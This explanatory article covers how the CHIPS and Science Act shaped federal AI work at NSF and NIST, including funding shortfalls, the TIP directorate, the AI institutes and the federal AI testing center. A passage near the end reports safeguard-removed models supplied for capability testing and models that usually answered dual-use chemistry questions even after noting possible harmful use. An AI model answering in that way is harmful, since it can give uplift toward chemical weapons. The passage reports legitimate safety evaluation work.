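# Artificial intelligence research provisions in the CHIPS and Science Act

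## The research half of the act and what an authorization does

The CHIPS and Science Act (Public Law 117-167), which President Joe Biden signed on August 9, 2022, subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing in the United States and, in a much longer second part, sets out what federal science agencies should do over the following five years. Its artificial intelligence provisions are scattered through the research part rather than collected in their own title. Most concern three agencies: the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research outside medicine; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards; and the Department of Energy, which runs some of the world's largest supercomputers.

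In Division A, the chips half, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 117-167* (2023) uses the words "there is appropriated", followed by a sum. Section 102 puts $50 billion into a Commerce Department fund for fiscal years (FY) 2022 to 2026 and another $2.7 billion into three smaller funds. (The government's fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends.) The act provided this money as soon as Biden signed it. Division B, formally the Research and Development, Competition, and Innovation Act, mostly authorizes spending. An authorization is a law that sets up or continues a program and states how much Congress may later spend on it. Congress must then pass an appropriation to provide the money, usually one fiscal year at a time.

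Division A gave NSF $200 million over five years to train microelectronics workers. Division B authorized about $81 billion for the agency as a whole, but NSF could receive that money only if Congress provided it in later laws.

### Two competition bills

Division B grew out of rival bills on competition with China. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, proposed the Endless Frontier Act, which would have given NSF a large technology directorate and a list of technologies to concentrate on, including AI. The Senate included a version of it in the United States Innovation and Competition Act, which it passed 68 to 32 on June 8, 2021. The House Science Committee preferred separate bills that enlarged NSF and the Energy Department's science office along more traditional lines. House leaders later included these in the America COMPETES Act of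 2022, which passed the House 222 to 210 on February 4, 2022, with almost no Republican support.

By July 2022 negotiators had still not reconciled the House and Senate bills. Senate leaders combined the chips money, which was the urgent part, with research text that the science committees had largely agreed on, and put both into an unrelated House bill. The Senate passed it on July 27 by 64 to 33, and the House passed it the next day by 243 to 187. The statute's official heading still describes an act making appropriations for the legislative branch, because that was the unrelated bill's original purpose. The titles on the three science agencies keep the House's "for the Future" names, while the list of key technology focus areas that guides NSF's new directorate comes mainly from the Senate.

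### From ceiling to money

The congressional committees that oversee science policy write authorizations. In section 10303 of the act, for example, they specified a total authorization for NSF for each year from FY 2023 to FY 2027, with separate amounts for its six accounts and a handful of programs.

Each year the president then sends Congress a budget request, which need not match the authorization. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), for example, is dated April 3, 2026. Different committees, the House and Senate Appropriations Committees, draft the spending bills. The bill for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies funds NSF, which competes for that money with the FBI, the census and the space program.

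In Public Law 119-74, of January 23, 2026, Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion in six paragraphs, none of which mentions artificial intelligence. They provide $7,176.5 million for research, $938.25 million for science education, $251 million for large equipment and facilities, and smaller amounts for administration, the governing board and the inspector general. The reports that accompany the bills give more detailed directions. For FY 2026, negotiators directed NSF to cut no directorate by more than 5 percent from its FY 2024 level, according to *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) by COSSA, a group that lobbies for social science research. Within such limits, NSF decides how to divide the research account.

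If Congress has not finished its appropriations bills by October 1, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that generally holds agencies at the previous year's funding level. Stopgaps are poorly suited to a law full of new programs because, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), they typically prohibit activities that had no funding the year before.

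Congress can appropriate more than an authorized amount, even though that amount is usually called a "ceiling". In FY 2023, the CyberCorps scholarship program, which trains security specialists for government, received $16 million more than its authorized amount, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*. Congress can also fund an agency that has no authorized total. NSF had none from FY 2014 to FY 2022 and still received between $7.2 billion and $8.8 billion a year.

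### What Congress authorized and what it provided

Total NSF funding was never likely to exceed the authorized ceilings. The table compares those ceilings with presidents' requests and enacted appropriations, in billions of dollars. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service, except for the FY 2026 appropriation, which is the total in the law itself, and the FY 2027 request, which comes from COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

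| Fiscal year | Ceiling | President's request | Appropriated | Gap below ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.90 | 10.49 | 9.88 | 2.02 (17%) |
| 2024 | 15.65 | 11.32 | 9.06 | 6.59 (42%) |
| 2025 | 16.71 | 10.18 | 9.06 | 7.65 (46%) |
| 2026 | 17.83 | 3.90 | 8.75 | 9.08 (51%) |
| 2027 | 18.92 | 3.96 | Not settled | – |

Over the first four years, Congress authorized $62.1 billion and appropriated $36.7 billion, a gap of $25.3 billion, or 41 percent. The gap widened every year because the authorized amounts rose steeply while appropriations gradually fell. Neither Joe Biden nor Donald Trump requested the full amount in any year.

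The FY 2023 figure includes a one-time supplement of $1.04 billion, without which NSF would have received $8.84 billion. The FY 2025 figure includes $234 million in construction funding that NSF never got to spend. Congress had labeled that money emergency funding, but the label takes effect only if the president agrees, and Trump did not agree when the decision came to him in March 2025.

FY 2027 is the last year for which section 10303 sets a ceiling, and it began without a full-year appropriation. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give NSF $7.0 billion, a cut of 20 percent. The Senate committee held back its draft for months. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reported its publication on November 12, and the committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $8.8 billion for NSF. A stopgap funds the government through December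 11, 2026, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) described another, running into February or March, as the most likely next step. If Congress settles on an amount between the two committees' figures, NSF will have received a little over half of the $81 billion authorized over five years, leaving a gap of $35 billion to $37 billion.

### The debt-limit deal

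Part of the explanation is the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, which Biden signed on June 3, 2023, ending a standoff with the Republican House Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, over the federal debt limit. The 2023 law capped total annual appropriations outside defense at about $704 billion for FY 2024 and $711 billion for FY 2025, but did not change section 10303. NSF's ceiling was still due to rise by $3.75 billion in FY 2024 alone. Under the cap, funding that increase would have required taking money from other domestic programs, such as housing or veterans' medical care, and appropriators did not do that.

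The caps also help explain the odd emergency label on the construction money, since emergency spending does not count against them. But they do not fully explain NSF's shortfall. Congress appropriated less than NSF's authorized amount before the caps existed, and fell short by a wider margin in FY 2026, when the binding caps had lapsed.

### Broken commitment or ordinary restraint

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that favors more research spending, calls the act's figures "funding commitments" and treats the multibillion-dollar shortfall as a failure to keep them. Its best evidence that NSF could use the money is that in FY 2020 the agency turned down more than 4,000 proposals, together worth $3.9 billion, that its reviewers had rated "Very Good" or better. The Congressional Research Service reports other advocates' arguments, including that even small sustained losses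 in federal science funding can harm later innovation, and that public research money tends to attract private investment rather than replace it.

Supporters of spending restraint argue that smaller science agencies would help balance the federal budget, that past funding increases have not produced a matching increase in discovery, and that the government should concentrate on fields that directly affect national competitiveness. The House Appropriations Committee takes this position in its summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, which says the bill "right-sizes federal agencies" and returns them to their core missions.

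The act did not legally commit Congress to spend the authorized amounts, because one Congress cannot oblige the next to spend. The charge that Congress broke a political commitment is also weaker than it looks. The 117th Congress set NSF's $11.9 billion ceiling for FY 2023 in the summer of 2022, then appropriated $2 billion less that December. Similarly, a 2002 law raised NSF's ceiling to $9.8 billion for FY 2007, and Congress provided $5.9 billion. Anyone who knew that record had reason to read the 2022 figures as a statement of ambition. Even lobbying groups have adjusted their requests. AAMC's *House Subcommittee Approves FY27 NSF Spending Bill* reports that the medical colleges' association signed a joint letter in March 2026 asking for at least $9.9 billion for NSF in FY 2027. That is about half of the ceiling for that year.

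The advocates' claim that NSF's funding is declining is better supported. Adjusted for inflation, its regular appropriations peaked in FY 2020 and have fallen every year since, even though Congress meant to enlarge the agency. It is harder to say how much of the promised growth NSF could have used well. Funding all those rejected proposals would raise its current budget to somewhat under $13 billion, still far below $18 billion.

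A shortfall in NSF's total funding is also a poor guide to its spending on AI. The Trump administration's FY 2026 request would have cut the agency by 57 percent, but AI was one of the few subjects the administration proposed to protect. It requested $655 million for AI, about 3 percent more than in FY 2024.

### What the 2020 law had already done

Much of Division B's AI content was not new. On January 1, 2021, Congress had enacted the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 as part of that year's defense policy law, over Trump's veto. The act set up a White House office to coordinate federal work on AI and gave duties to the same agencies that Division B addresses. It authorized NSF to support a network of AI research institutes, the first of which NSF had already announced in August 2020. It required NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI systems,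 and the Energy Department to run an AI research program. It also created a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared supply of computing, data and software for AI researchers. The task force was still at work when Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act.

Division B also takes its definition of artificial intelligence from the 2020 act. Section 10002, which holds the definitions, cites section 5002 of that act. The term there covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. The definition is broad enough to include both credit-scoring models and chatbots, and it predates the public release of ChatGPT by almost two years.

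With an older law underneath and uncertain money on top, the text of a provision in Division B reveals little about its effect. Four questions help to establish that for each agency:

1. Was the duty new in 2022? Some provisions repeat or extend what the 2020 act already required.
2. Was it mandatory or optional? In a statute "shall" imposes a duty and "may" gives permission, so an agency that ignores a "may" has broken no law.
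3. Was it funded? Congress can direct money to a program by name, or leave the agency to find it within a lump sum that also has to cover everything else.
4. Was it carried out, and on whose order? Agencies answer to the president as well as to Congress, and an agency may do what the act requires because an executive order demanded the same thing, or because it had started before 2022.

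## The National Science Foundation: the technology list, the new directorate and the AI institutes

NSF created its Directorate for Technology, Innovation, and Partnerships (TIP) early in 2022, before the act passed. Congressional appropriators had already approved the idea. According to the American Institute of Physics' *CHIPS and Science Act Enshrines Policy for New NSF Technology Directorate* (2022), TIP's first budget went mainly to programs NSF had moved from elsewhere in the agency, such as its small-business grants.

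Congress then gave TIP a legal basis, a mission and a much higher spending ceiling in subtitle G of the act's NSF title. TIP's mission is to support research with a practical use in mind, speed up the development of key technologies and train people to work on them.

### Ten technologies and five challenges

Two lists in section 10387 guide this work. The U.S. Congress started TIP off with ten key technology focus areas:

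1. AI, including machine learning and autonomous systems
2. Semiconductors, high-performance computing, and other advanced hardware and software
3. Quantum information science and technology
4. Advanced manufacturing, robotics and automation
5. Preventing disasters, natural or human-caused, or limiting their damage
6. Communications technology and immersive technology
7. Biotechnology, including genomics, synthetic biology and medical uses
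8. Storing and managing data, distributed ledgers, biometrics and cybersecurity
9. Energy and industrial efficiency, including batteries and new kinds of nuclear technology
10. New materials, such as composites, and ways of manufacturing them

The other list names five "societal, national, and geostrategic challenges": national security, manufacturing and industrial productivity, workforce training and skills gaps, climate change and environmental protection, and unequal access to education, opportunity and services. Including both lists was a compromise. According to AIP, senators worried about China wanted to fund strategic technologies, while the House wanted the directorate to address broader social and economic needs.

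NSF's director keeps both lists and can change them without a new law. The lists can hold at most ten technologies and five challenges, so a new entry has to replace an old one or merge with it. The director must review the lists every year and consult the head of TIP, the National Science Board (NSF's governing board) and a working group of federal agencies. For the technologies, the director must also consult the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the FBI, and consider industry's views. After each review, NSF must send Congress a report explaining its choices. By August 2027, NSF must also hire the National Academies to review both lists and assess whether federal spending on the listed technologies has led to new factories and jobs.

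NSF does not appear to have revised the technology list. Its 2024 investment plan, the *TIP Roadmap*, kept all ten areas. In its *Request for Information on Key Technology Focus Areas* (2025), NSF asked the public which areas to add, drop or redefine, and comments closed on July 21, 2025. The U.S. Code's *Challenges and focus areas* still listed the original ten on August 15, 2026, but that shows only that Congress had not amended the section.

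Section 10387 requires an annual review of the technology list, but the roadmap provides for an assessment of the technologies every three years.

### Changing priorities within the list

The list stayed the same, but NSF narrowed its priorities within it. The agency concluded in the roadmap that TIP's budget was too small for significant progress in ten areas at once, so for the next three years it would concentrate on four: AI, biotechnology, advanced communications, and data storage and cybersecurity. It chose them by asking where the United States most urgently needed to catch up or pull ahead, and where TIP's kinds of funding could help most. Many TIP programs remained open to all ten areas.

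The Trump administration then chose a different group. The TIP chapter of NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* names AI, quantum information science and biotechnology. The FY 2027 request makes AI and quantum science "Frontier Initiatives" for the whole agency. It gives a separate label, "Focal Points", to advanced materials and manufacturing and to biotechnology, including neuroscience. All four subjects are on the 2022 list, but they do not include communications or data storage, which made up half of TIP's 2024 selection. NSF's *Summary tables* for the request describes the investment themes as supporting the administration's priorities.

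AI has been in every version of the list, most recently as "super intelligence". On September 29, 2026, Trump issued Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", and NSF began replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in its public material, though Section 10387 still uses it. NSF now presents super intelligence as one of its four major initiatives, alongside biotechnology, quantum and the science workforce. Its *Super Intelligence* page lists existing programs, including the AI institutes and the pilot version of NAIRR.

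Congress put AI first on its technology list in 2022, but it is hard to credit the list for AI's position since then, because two administrations that agreed on little else in science policy both wanted to fund AI. The technologies they disagreed on are a better test of the list's influence, and among those, the president's preferences decided which got priority.

### What a place on the list is worth

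AI's place on the list makes it eligible for programs that NSF must run through TIP. The table gives the amounts Congress authorized for them for FY 2023 through FY 2027.

| Program | What it pays for | Authorized |
|---|---|---|
| Regional Innovation Engines (section 10388) | Regional coalitions working on at least one listed technology | $6.5 billion, shared with the accelerators |
| Translation Accelerators (10389) | Partnerships that bring listed technologies to market, with at least 25% of the money from outside the federal government | See above |
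| Test beds (10390) | Facilities for trying out new critical technologies | No separate amount |
| Planning and capacity awards (10391) | Technology transfer at universities, up to $1 million a year per award | $3.1 billion |
| Entrepreneurial fellowships (10392) | Scientists and engineers moving inventions out of the laboratory | $125 million |
| Scholarships and fellowships (10393) | Students and postdoctoral researchers in the listed technologies | $4.0 billion |
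| Research and development awards (10394) | Projects in the listed technologies | $1.0 billion |

None of these programs reserves money for AI. An Engine devoted to batteries satisfies section 10388 as fully as one devoted to machine learning, and NSF could meet every requirement in the table while spending very little on AI. The director may also make "limited investments" in subjects outside both lists. The requirements are worded as mandatory, but most depend on TIP's funding.

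The list also has some influence outside NSF. Gowder, writing for SSTI, an organization that promotes regional technology development, notes that it has been an important factor in the Commerce Department's Tech Hubs as well as in the Engines. Both programs expect a region to build on a critical technology where it already has some strength, which gives regions with an established AI industry an advantage.

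NSF has sometimes credited a different authority for work that resembles what the act requires. Section 10390 called for a test-bed program in 2022, but in 2025 NSF presented its AI test beds as part of the White House AI Action Plan, along with new AI institutes and the next phase of NAIRR.

### TIP's $16 billion ceiling

In 2019, Schumer first proposed spending $100 billion over five years on technology research through NSF. The Senate bill of 2021 reduced that to $29 billion for the new directorate (TIP), and the House proposed about $13 billion. The final ceilings for TIP totaled $16.3 billion: $1.5 billion for FY 2023, $3.35 billion for FY 2024, $3.55 billion for FY 2025, $3.8 billion for FY 2026 and $4.1 billion for FY 2027.

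People often quote a figure of about $20 billion instead. That figure includes the $4.0 billion for scholarships and fellowships under section 10393, which brings the total to $20.3 billion. TIP is supposed to direct that program, but Congress placed the money under NSF's science education account.

NSF had budgeted $450 million for TIP in FY 2022, and Biden requested $880 million for FY 2023, according to AIP. The request was little more than half of that year's ceiling. The directorate received about $660 million in FY 2023 and about $620 million, less than a fifth of the ceiling, in FY 2024. For FY 2026, when the ceiling was $3.8 billion, the negotiators' 5 percent limit on cuts to any directorate protected roughly $590 million for TIP.

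NSF immediately faced difficult choices between programs. It made the Engines its flagship and proposed to spend $200 million on up to ten of them in FY 2023. Dan Reed, then chair of the National Science Board, and Darío Gil, a board member, calculated that funding a quarter of the proposals would cost $400 million that year. Congress wanted a balance between the Engines and the Translation Accelerators, but by November 2022 the administration had not requested any money specifically for the accelerators.

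NSF's *TIP Timeline* dates the announcement of a larger commitment, X-Labs, to May 14, 2026. The initiative for "generational breakthrough science efforts" is worth $1.5 billion, more than two years of TIP's budget at its FY 2024 level. The same month, TIP launched Tech Accelerators, which NSF describes as helping teams build companies around technologies that early-stage investors neglect. The name resembles that of the accelerators in section 10389, but NSF began by requesting comments on how the program should work.

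TIP's budget also limits how much the technology list can matter for AI. NSF reports on its Super Intelligence page that it invests over $700 million a year in AI, more than TIP's entire budget in FY 2023 or FY 2024. Most of TIP's budget in those years went to things other than AI, so much of NSF's AI money must come from directorates that subtitle G does not govern, such as the one for computer science.

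### The AI institutes

The National AI Research Institutes are NSF's best-known AI program, and they predate both TIP and the act. Each institute is a team that works on a single theme for about five years. One university leads it, usually with partners at several others. NSF typically provides $16 million to $20 million through a cooperative agreement, a type of grant that involves the agency in the work more than usual. Other federal agencies, companies and foundations often share the cost.

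The institutes' themes range from the mathematics of machine learning to farming and school teaching. NSF asks most institutes to advance both AI and a field that uses it. In one call for proposals, quoted by AIP, the agency explained that it says "use-inspired" instead of "applied" because it wants work that "goes beyond merely applying known techniques".

| Year of award | Awards | Total, including partners' money |
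|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 institutes | $140 million |
| 2021 | 11 institutes | $220 million |
| 2023 | 7 institutes | $140 million |
| 2024 | 2 institutes, both for astronomy | $40 million |
| 2025 | 5 institutes and a central hub | $100 million |

The first two rounds, before the act, funded 18 institutes for $360 million. The three rounds after it funded 14 institutes and the central hub for $280 million. Some of the 2025 awards renewed institutes from the 2020 round. NSF had opened the competition for the 2023 round before Biden signed the act. The Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and science, shared the cost of the astronomy institutes.

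The partners for the 2025 round were the bank Capital One and the chipmaker Intel. Campus Technology's *NSF Invests $100 Million in National AI Research Institutes* (2025) lists mental health, materials discovery and human-AI collaboration among the subjects. NSF tied the investment to the White House AI Action Plan.

The 2022 act therefore does not appear to have expanded the AI institutes. Subtitle G creates Engines, accelerators and test beds but does not mention the institutes, and section 10303 sets no amount for them. Their legal basis remains the 2020 AI Initiative Act. The 2022 act might have helped indirectly by authorizing a larger NSF budget, but NSF never received that budget.

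### Scholarships for government AI workers

Section 10313(d) deals only with AI, which no provision in subtitle G does. It grew out of *To establish a Federal artificial intelligence scholarship-for-service program* (U.S. Senate, 2021), a bill that Senators Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, introduced in April 2021. The scholarship program was modeled on CyberCorps, which pays for students' degrees in return for government work.

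NSF had to report within a year, by August 9, 2023, on whether the government needed a scholarship program for AI and whether one was feasible. The director could then establish the program but did not have to. A scholarship would cover tuition, fees and a stipend for up to three years, and the student would then work on AI for a federal, state, local or tribal government, or certain related bodies, for as long as the scholarship had lasted. A student who broke the agreement would have to repay the money. Congress authorized no separate sum for the report or the program, although section 10303 authorized one for CyberCorps.

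NSF (2024) delivered the report after the deadline and answered yes to both questions. The agency estimated that at least 10,000 federal employees worked with AI or had AI skills. It projected that federal agencies would have to hire between 730 and 1,100 new AI workers in 2028 if the AI workforce grew by 17.6 percent over five years, and between 2,300 and 3,400 if it doubled. The shortage looked worst among people with master's degrees and doctorates. Universities had trouble hiring enough faculty to teach more students.

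These estimates are rough. The government had no job code for AI work, so NSF inferred the size of the workforce from occupations, job advertisements and online profiles. It also made its projections before the Trump administration began shrinking the federal workforce in 2025. The case for a scholarship is based partly on interviews with 11 universities. Five of them said a scholarship would be an important incentive for their students to enter federal service.

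NSF extended CyberCorps to AI in time for the 2026 competition and renamed it CyberAICorps, rather than setting up a separate AI program. The call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*, cites the 2022 provision as one of two laws that authorize the program. It also cites Executive Order 14277, in which Trump directed agencies to prioritize AI in such scholarships. NSF had the legal power to make this change from the time it submitted its report, but used it only after the order.

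The new scholarships are narrower than Congress allowed. Students on the AI track must take at least four courses in AI and two in cybersecurity, and the track prepares them to protect AI systems. Section 10313(d) would also cover someone who wanted to use AI in fields such as weather forecasting or benefits administration. It also allows for part-time students and faculty members on sabbatical, while the new scholarships require full-time study.

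NSF made the first awards to 14 universities, including Arizona State, Texas A&M and Vanderbilt. At the maximum of $2.5 million each, the awards would cost $35 million.

### Technology and basic research

The House and Senate never fully settled whether an agency known for basic research should have a directorate for technology. Supporters argue that research moves into use faster when the people who need it are involved early. Erwin Gianchandani, TIP's first head, urged researchers to "think about the users, the beneficiaries, the consumers" from the start. This argument fits AI well because problems in medicine or materials science can expose weaknesses in existing AI methods and lead to new ones.

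Those who worry about basic research point out that nobody can reliably pick the important technologies in advance, and AI is one of their best examples. The Association of American Universities, in *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026), traces today's AI tools to basic research on neural networks that NSF supported fifty years ago. A list of promising technologies from that time could easily have left neural networks out. Barfield (2024), in *The National Science Foundation*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, describes the agency as "juggling" basic research and work on selected technologies.

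Congress tried to avoid the conflict by authorizing growth for both TIP and the rest of NSF's research. Excluding TIP's share, the ceiling for NSF's research account was to rise 40 percent, from $7.55 billion in FY 2023 to $10.6 billion in FY 2027. Congress also barred TIP's head from supervising any other directorate and told NSF to avoid duplicating work.

That plan depended on funding that NSF did not receive. The whole research account received about $7.18 billion in FY 2026, less than Congress had envisaged three years earlier for the directorates other than TIP alone. When the budget is not growing, any increase for TIP has to come from other parts of NSF.

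The amounts so far do not support a strong claim that TIP has crowded out basic research. TIP received about 9 percent of the research account in FY 2024, compared with the 28 percent it would have received by FY 2027 under the ceilings, and much of its early budget paid for programs that NSF already had. Cuts to the agency as a whole are a larger threat to basic research. X-Labs could change the balance if NSF pays for it without new appropriations. Section 10399A requires the National Academies to evaluate TIP in 2028, after six years of operation, including its effect on NSF's "primary science mission".

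## NIST: standards, testing and risk management for AI

The CHIPS and Science Act gave NIST a list of AI subjects to work on, most of them in section 10232. The act did not make NIST a regulator, and a company can still ignore its advice on AI without breaking federal law.

### Section 10232, clause by clause

The U.S. Congress opened section 10232 by telling NIST's director to "continue to support" AI and data science and to carry out the 2020 AI Initiative Act. It then listed five things NIST "shall" do:

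1. Expand its capabilities, including scientific staff and research infrastructure
2. Support measurement research for advanced chips and other hardware designed for AI
3. Support technical standards and guidelines that promote safe and trustworthy AI
4. Create a framework for managing the risks of AI systems
5. Develop and publish cybersecurity tools, encryption methods and best practices for AI and data science

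The third clause names eight aims for the standards: accuracy, explainability, privacy, reliability, robustness, safety, security and "mitigation of harmful bias".

The second half of the section permits but does not require NIST to establish testbeds for AI, including testbeds for studying what makes a system fail, malfunction or succumb to an attack.

NIST was already responsible for much of this work before the 2022 act. The U.S. Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2021) set out an AI mission that included a risk framework, standards for trustworthy AI and ways to test for bias in training data and applications.

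| Subject in section 10232 | Status in 2022 | Status under the 2020 law |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and infrastructure | Required | No equivalent |
| AI chips and hardware | Required | Allowed |
| Standards for trustworthy AI | Required | Required |
| Risk management framework | Required | Required within two years |
| Cybersecurity tools and encryption | Required | Allowed in part, as work on security practices |
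| Testbeds | Allowed | No equivalent |

Expanding NIST's staff and infrastructure is the clearest new duty and the one that depends most on money. The clause on the risk framework changed nothing in practice. NIST had published a first draft of the framework in March 2022, five months before Biden signed the act, and it released a second draft nine days after the signing.

### Cyber defense, biometrics, hiring and international standards

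Four other sections in the NIST title affect its AI work. Section 10224(b) requires research and testing to improve AI that defends computer networks. NIST must produce data sets for training such systems and compare how well different network architectures strengthen security.

Section 10226 covers biometrics, the identification of people by their faces, fingerprints, voices or other physical traits. NIST must offer vendors a test program, measure the accuracy and bias of their products, and publish the findings for a general audience. It must also prioritize products from companies headquartered in the United States. NIST had tested face recognition since 2000, so Congress largely wrote an existing practice into law.

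Section 10244 lets NIST hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. This new power expires on August 9, 2027. Fifteen is a small number for an agency that has to compete with AI companies for staff.

Section 10245 makes NIST's director responsible for coordinating federal agencies' work on international standards. It also requires a five-year pilot program of grants to help small businesses, universities and nonprofits take part in international standards organizations, since travel costs and membership fees can keep them out. Congress set aside no separate sum for the grants. The section describes voluntary standards, developed through an "industry-led process", as the cornerstone of the American system.

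The one exception to the voluntary rule is section 10246, which lets the commerce secretary make standards based on NIST's work mandatory for the federal government's information systems.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published the framework on January 26, 2023, a few weeks after the two-year deadline recorded in the copy of the 2020 law kept by Lexaris, a legal monitoring service. The framework is a guide for organizations that build or use AI, and it sorts their work into four functions:

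- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks and what rules they follow.
- **Map:** establish what the system is for, who uses it and whom it could harm.
- **Measure:** test the system and track the risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to accept, reduce or avoid, and act on the decision.

Suppose a hospital wants software that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. Under Govern, the hospital names a doctor with the authority to switch the software off. Under Map, staff notice that the developer trained it on data from adults, although the hospital also treats children. Under Measure, they count missed cases and false alarms for each age group and find that the software misses many sick children. Under Manage, the hospital limits the software to adult wards and repeats the test every few months. The framework sets no limit on missed cases, so the hospital has to decide how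 many are too many.

This flexibility lets a bank and a hospital use the same framework, but an organization can also follow it and still deploy a risky system. Organizations do not have to report using the framework, so evidence of how widely it is used is mostly anecdotal. For example, News From The States reported that Bhavin Shah, the head of the AI company Moveworks, told a House hearing that the firm followed many of NIST's recommendations.

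Other governments' laws have given the framework some legal weight. When it came out, AIwire's *NIST Puts AI Risk Management on the Map with New Framework* (2023) quoted a lawyer, Andrew Burt, who thought it could well define the standard legal approach to AI risk. *Incentives or Obligations?* (Fryc) describes how state legislatures have since pointed companies to it. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 offers a defense to companies that find their own violations through an internal review, if they also substantially follow NIST's companion guide for generative AI or a similar framework. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, drafted a bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) that would require federal agencies to use the framework.

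### From the AI Safety Institute to the Center

President Biden gave NIST a longer and more urgent list of AI tasks in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. The order called for a generative AI version of the framework, guidelines for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws) and help providing test environments. In July 2024 NIST released Dioptra, software for measuring how attacks degrade an AI model. Dioptra closely matches the testbed clause in section 10232, but NIST presented it as part of its response to the executive order.

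Two days after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department announced a U.S. AI Safety Institute within NIST to carry out much of this work. Neither the 2020 law nor the 2022 act called for such an institute, and the order did not mention it by name. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models, and it ran joint tests with its British counterpart.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but the institute remained in place. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to an updated note on NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Lutnick also made it the government's main point of contact for companies that want their models tested. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gives the Center seventeen assignments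 by NIST's count.

Both bodies therefore depended on executive branch decisions. The 2020 and 2022 laws allow NIST to develop guidelines, test AI systems and sign research agreements, which covers much of what the Center does. But they do not require NIST to have a center, so a commerce secretary can rename it, redirect it or close it without asking Congress.

Following Trump's order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", the Center changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

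### What the Center does in late 2026

The Center tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and helps industry develop voluntary standards. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

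Companies submit their models voluntarily. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the Center announced agreements in May 2026 with Google, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before release, and had by then renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST (2026) explained that developers often supply versions with some or all safeguards removed so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Some tests can take place in classified settings, and a task force on national security risks includes experts from more than ten agencies.

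Chinese developers have signed no such agreements, but many publish their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so anyone can download and test the models. The Center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

One recent project measures "uplift", or how much more people can do with a model than without it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the Center. The questions are ambiguous because the same process might yield a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, while the best reached about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale keeps the questions private so that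 developers cannot train models on them.

Answering questions is easier than laboratory work, so the results do not show that a novice with a chatbot could make a weapon. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives guidance on designing studies that measure how much a chatbot helps, and is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

The Center's findings can matter even though its tests are voluntary. The Center lists on NIST's website an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI. A company whose AI does poorly in an evaluation could then lose a federal customer.

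Other parts of NIST also test AI. In July 2026, the agency introduced a separate platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026). NIST also has centers for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure, which will carry out two projects for the Genesis Mission, a national program on AI for science (NIST, 2026).

NIST's place in AI standards is less certain than this activity suggests. In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton may let leading companies set up their own organization for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). That organization could adopt NIST's methods, but it could also compete with NIST.

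### Harmful bias and the AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan recommended that NIST revise the risk framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The administration argued that AI used by the government should be objective and free of ideological bias.

The plan did not call for NIST to stop measuring harmful bias, but that subject overlaps with diversity, equity and inclusion in the framework. Under one category of the Govern function, organizations should prioritize diversity, equity and inclusion when they manage AI risks. The framework also lists "fair – with harmful bias managed" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST could keep this passage on bias while deleting the one on diversity.

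NIST does not appear to have published a revised AI Risk Management Framework. Its *Super intelligence* page, updated on September 30, 2026, still lists the framework, along with a proposed supplement for critical infrastructure.

NIST's priorities have changed. In March 2025, before the plan, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the institute's research partners a new agreement in which it dropped "AI fairness" and "AI safety" from the skills it sought and asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The Center's current description of its tasks mentions neither fairness nor harmful bias.

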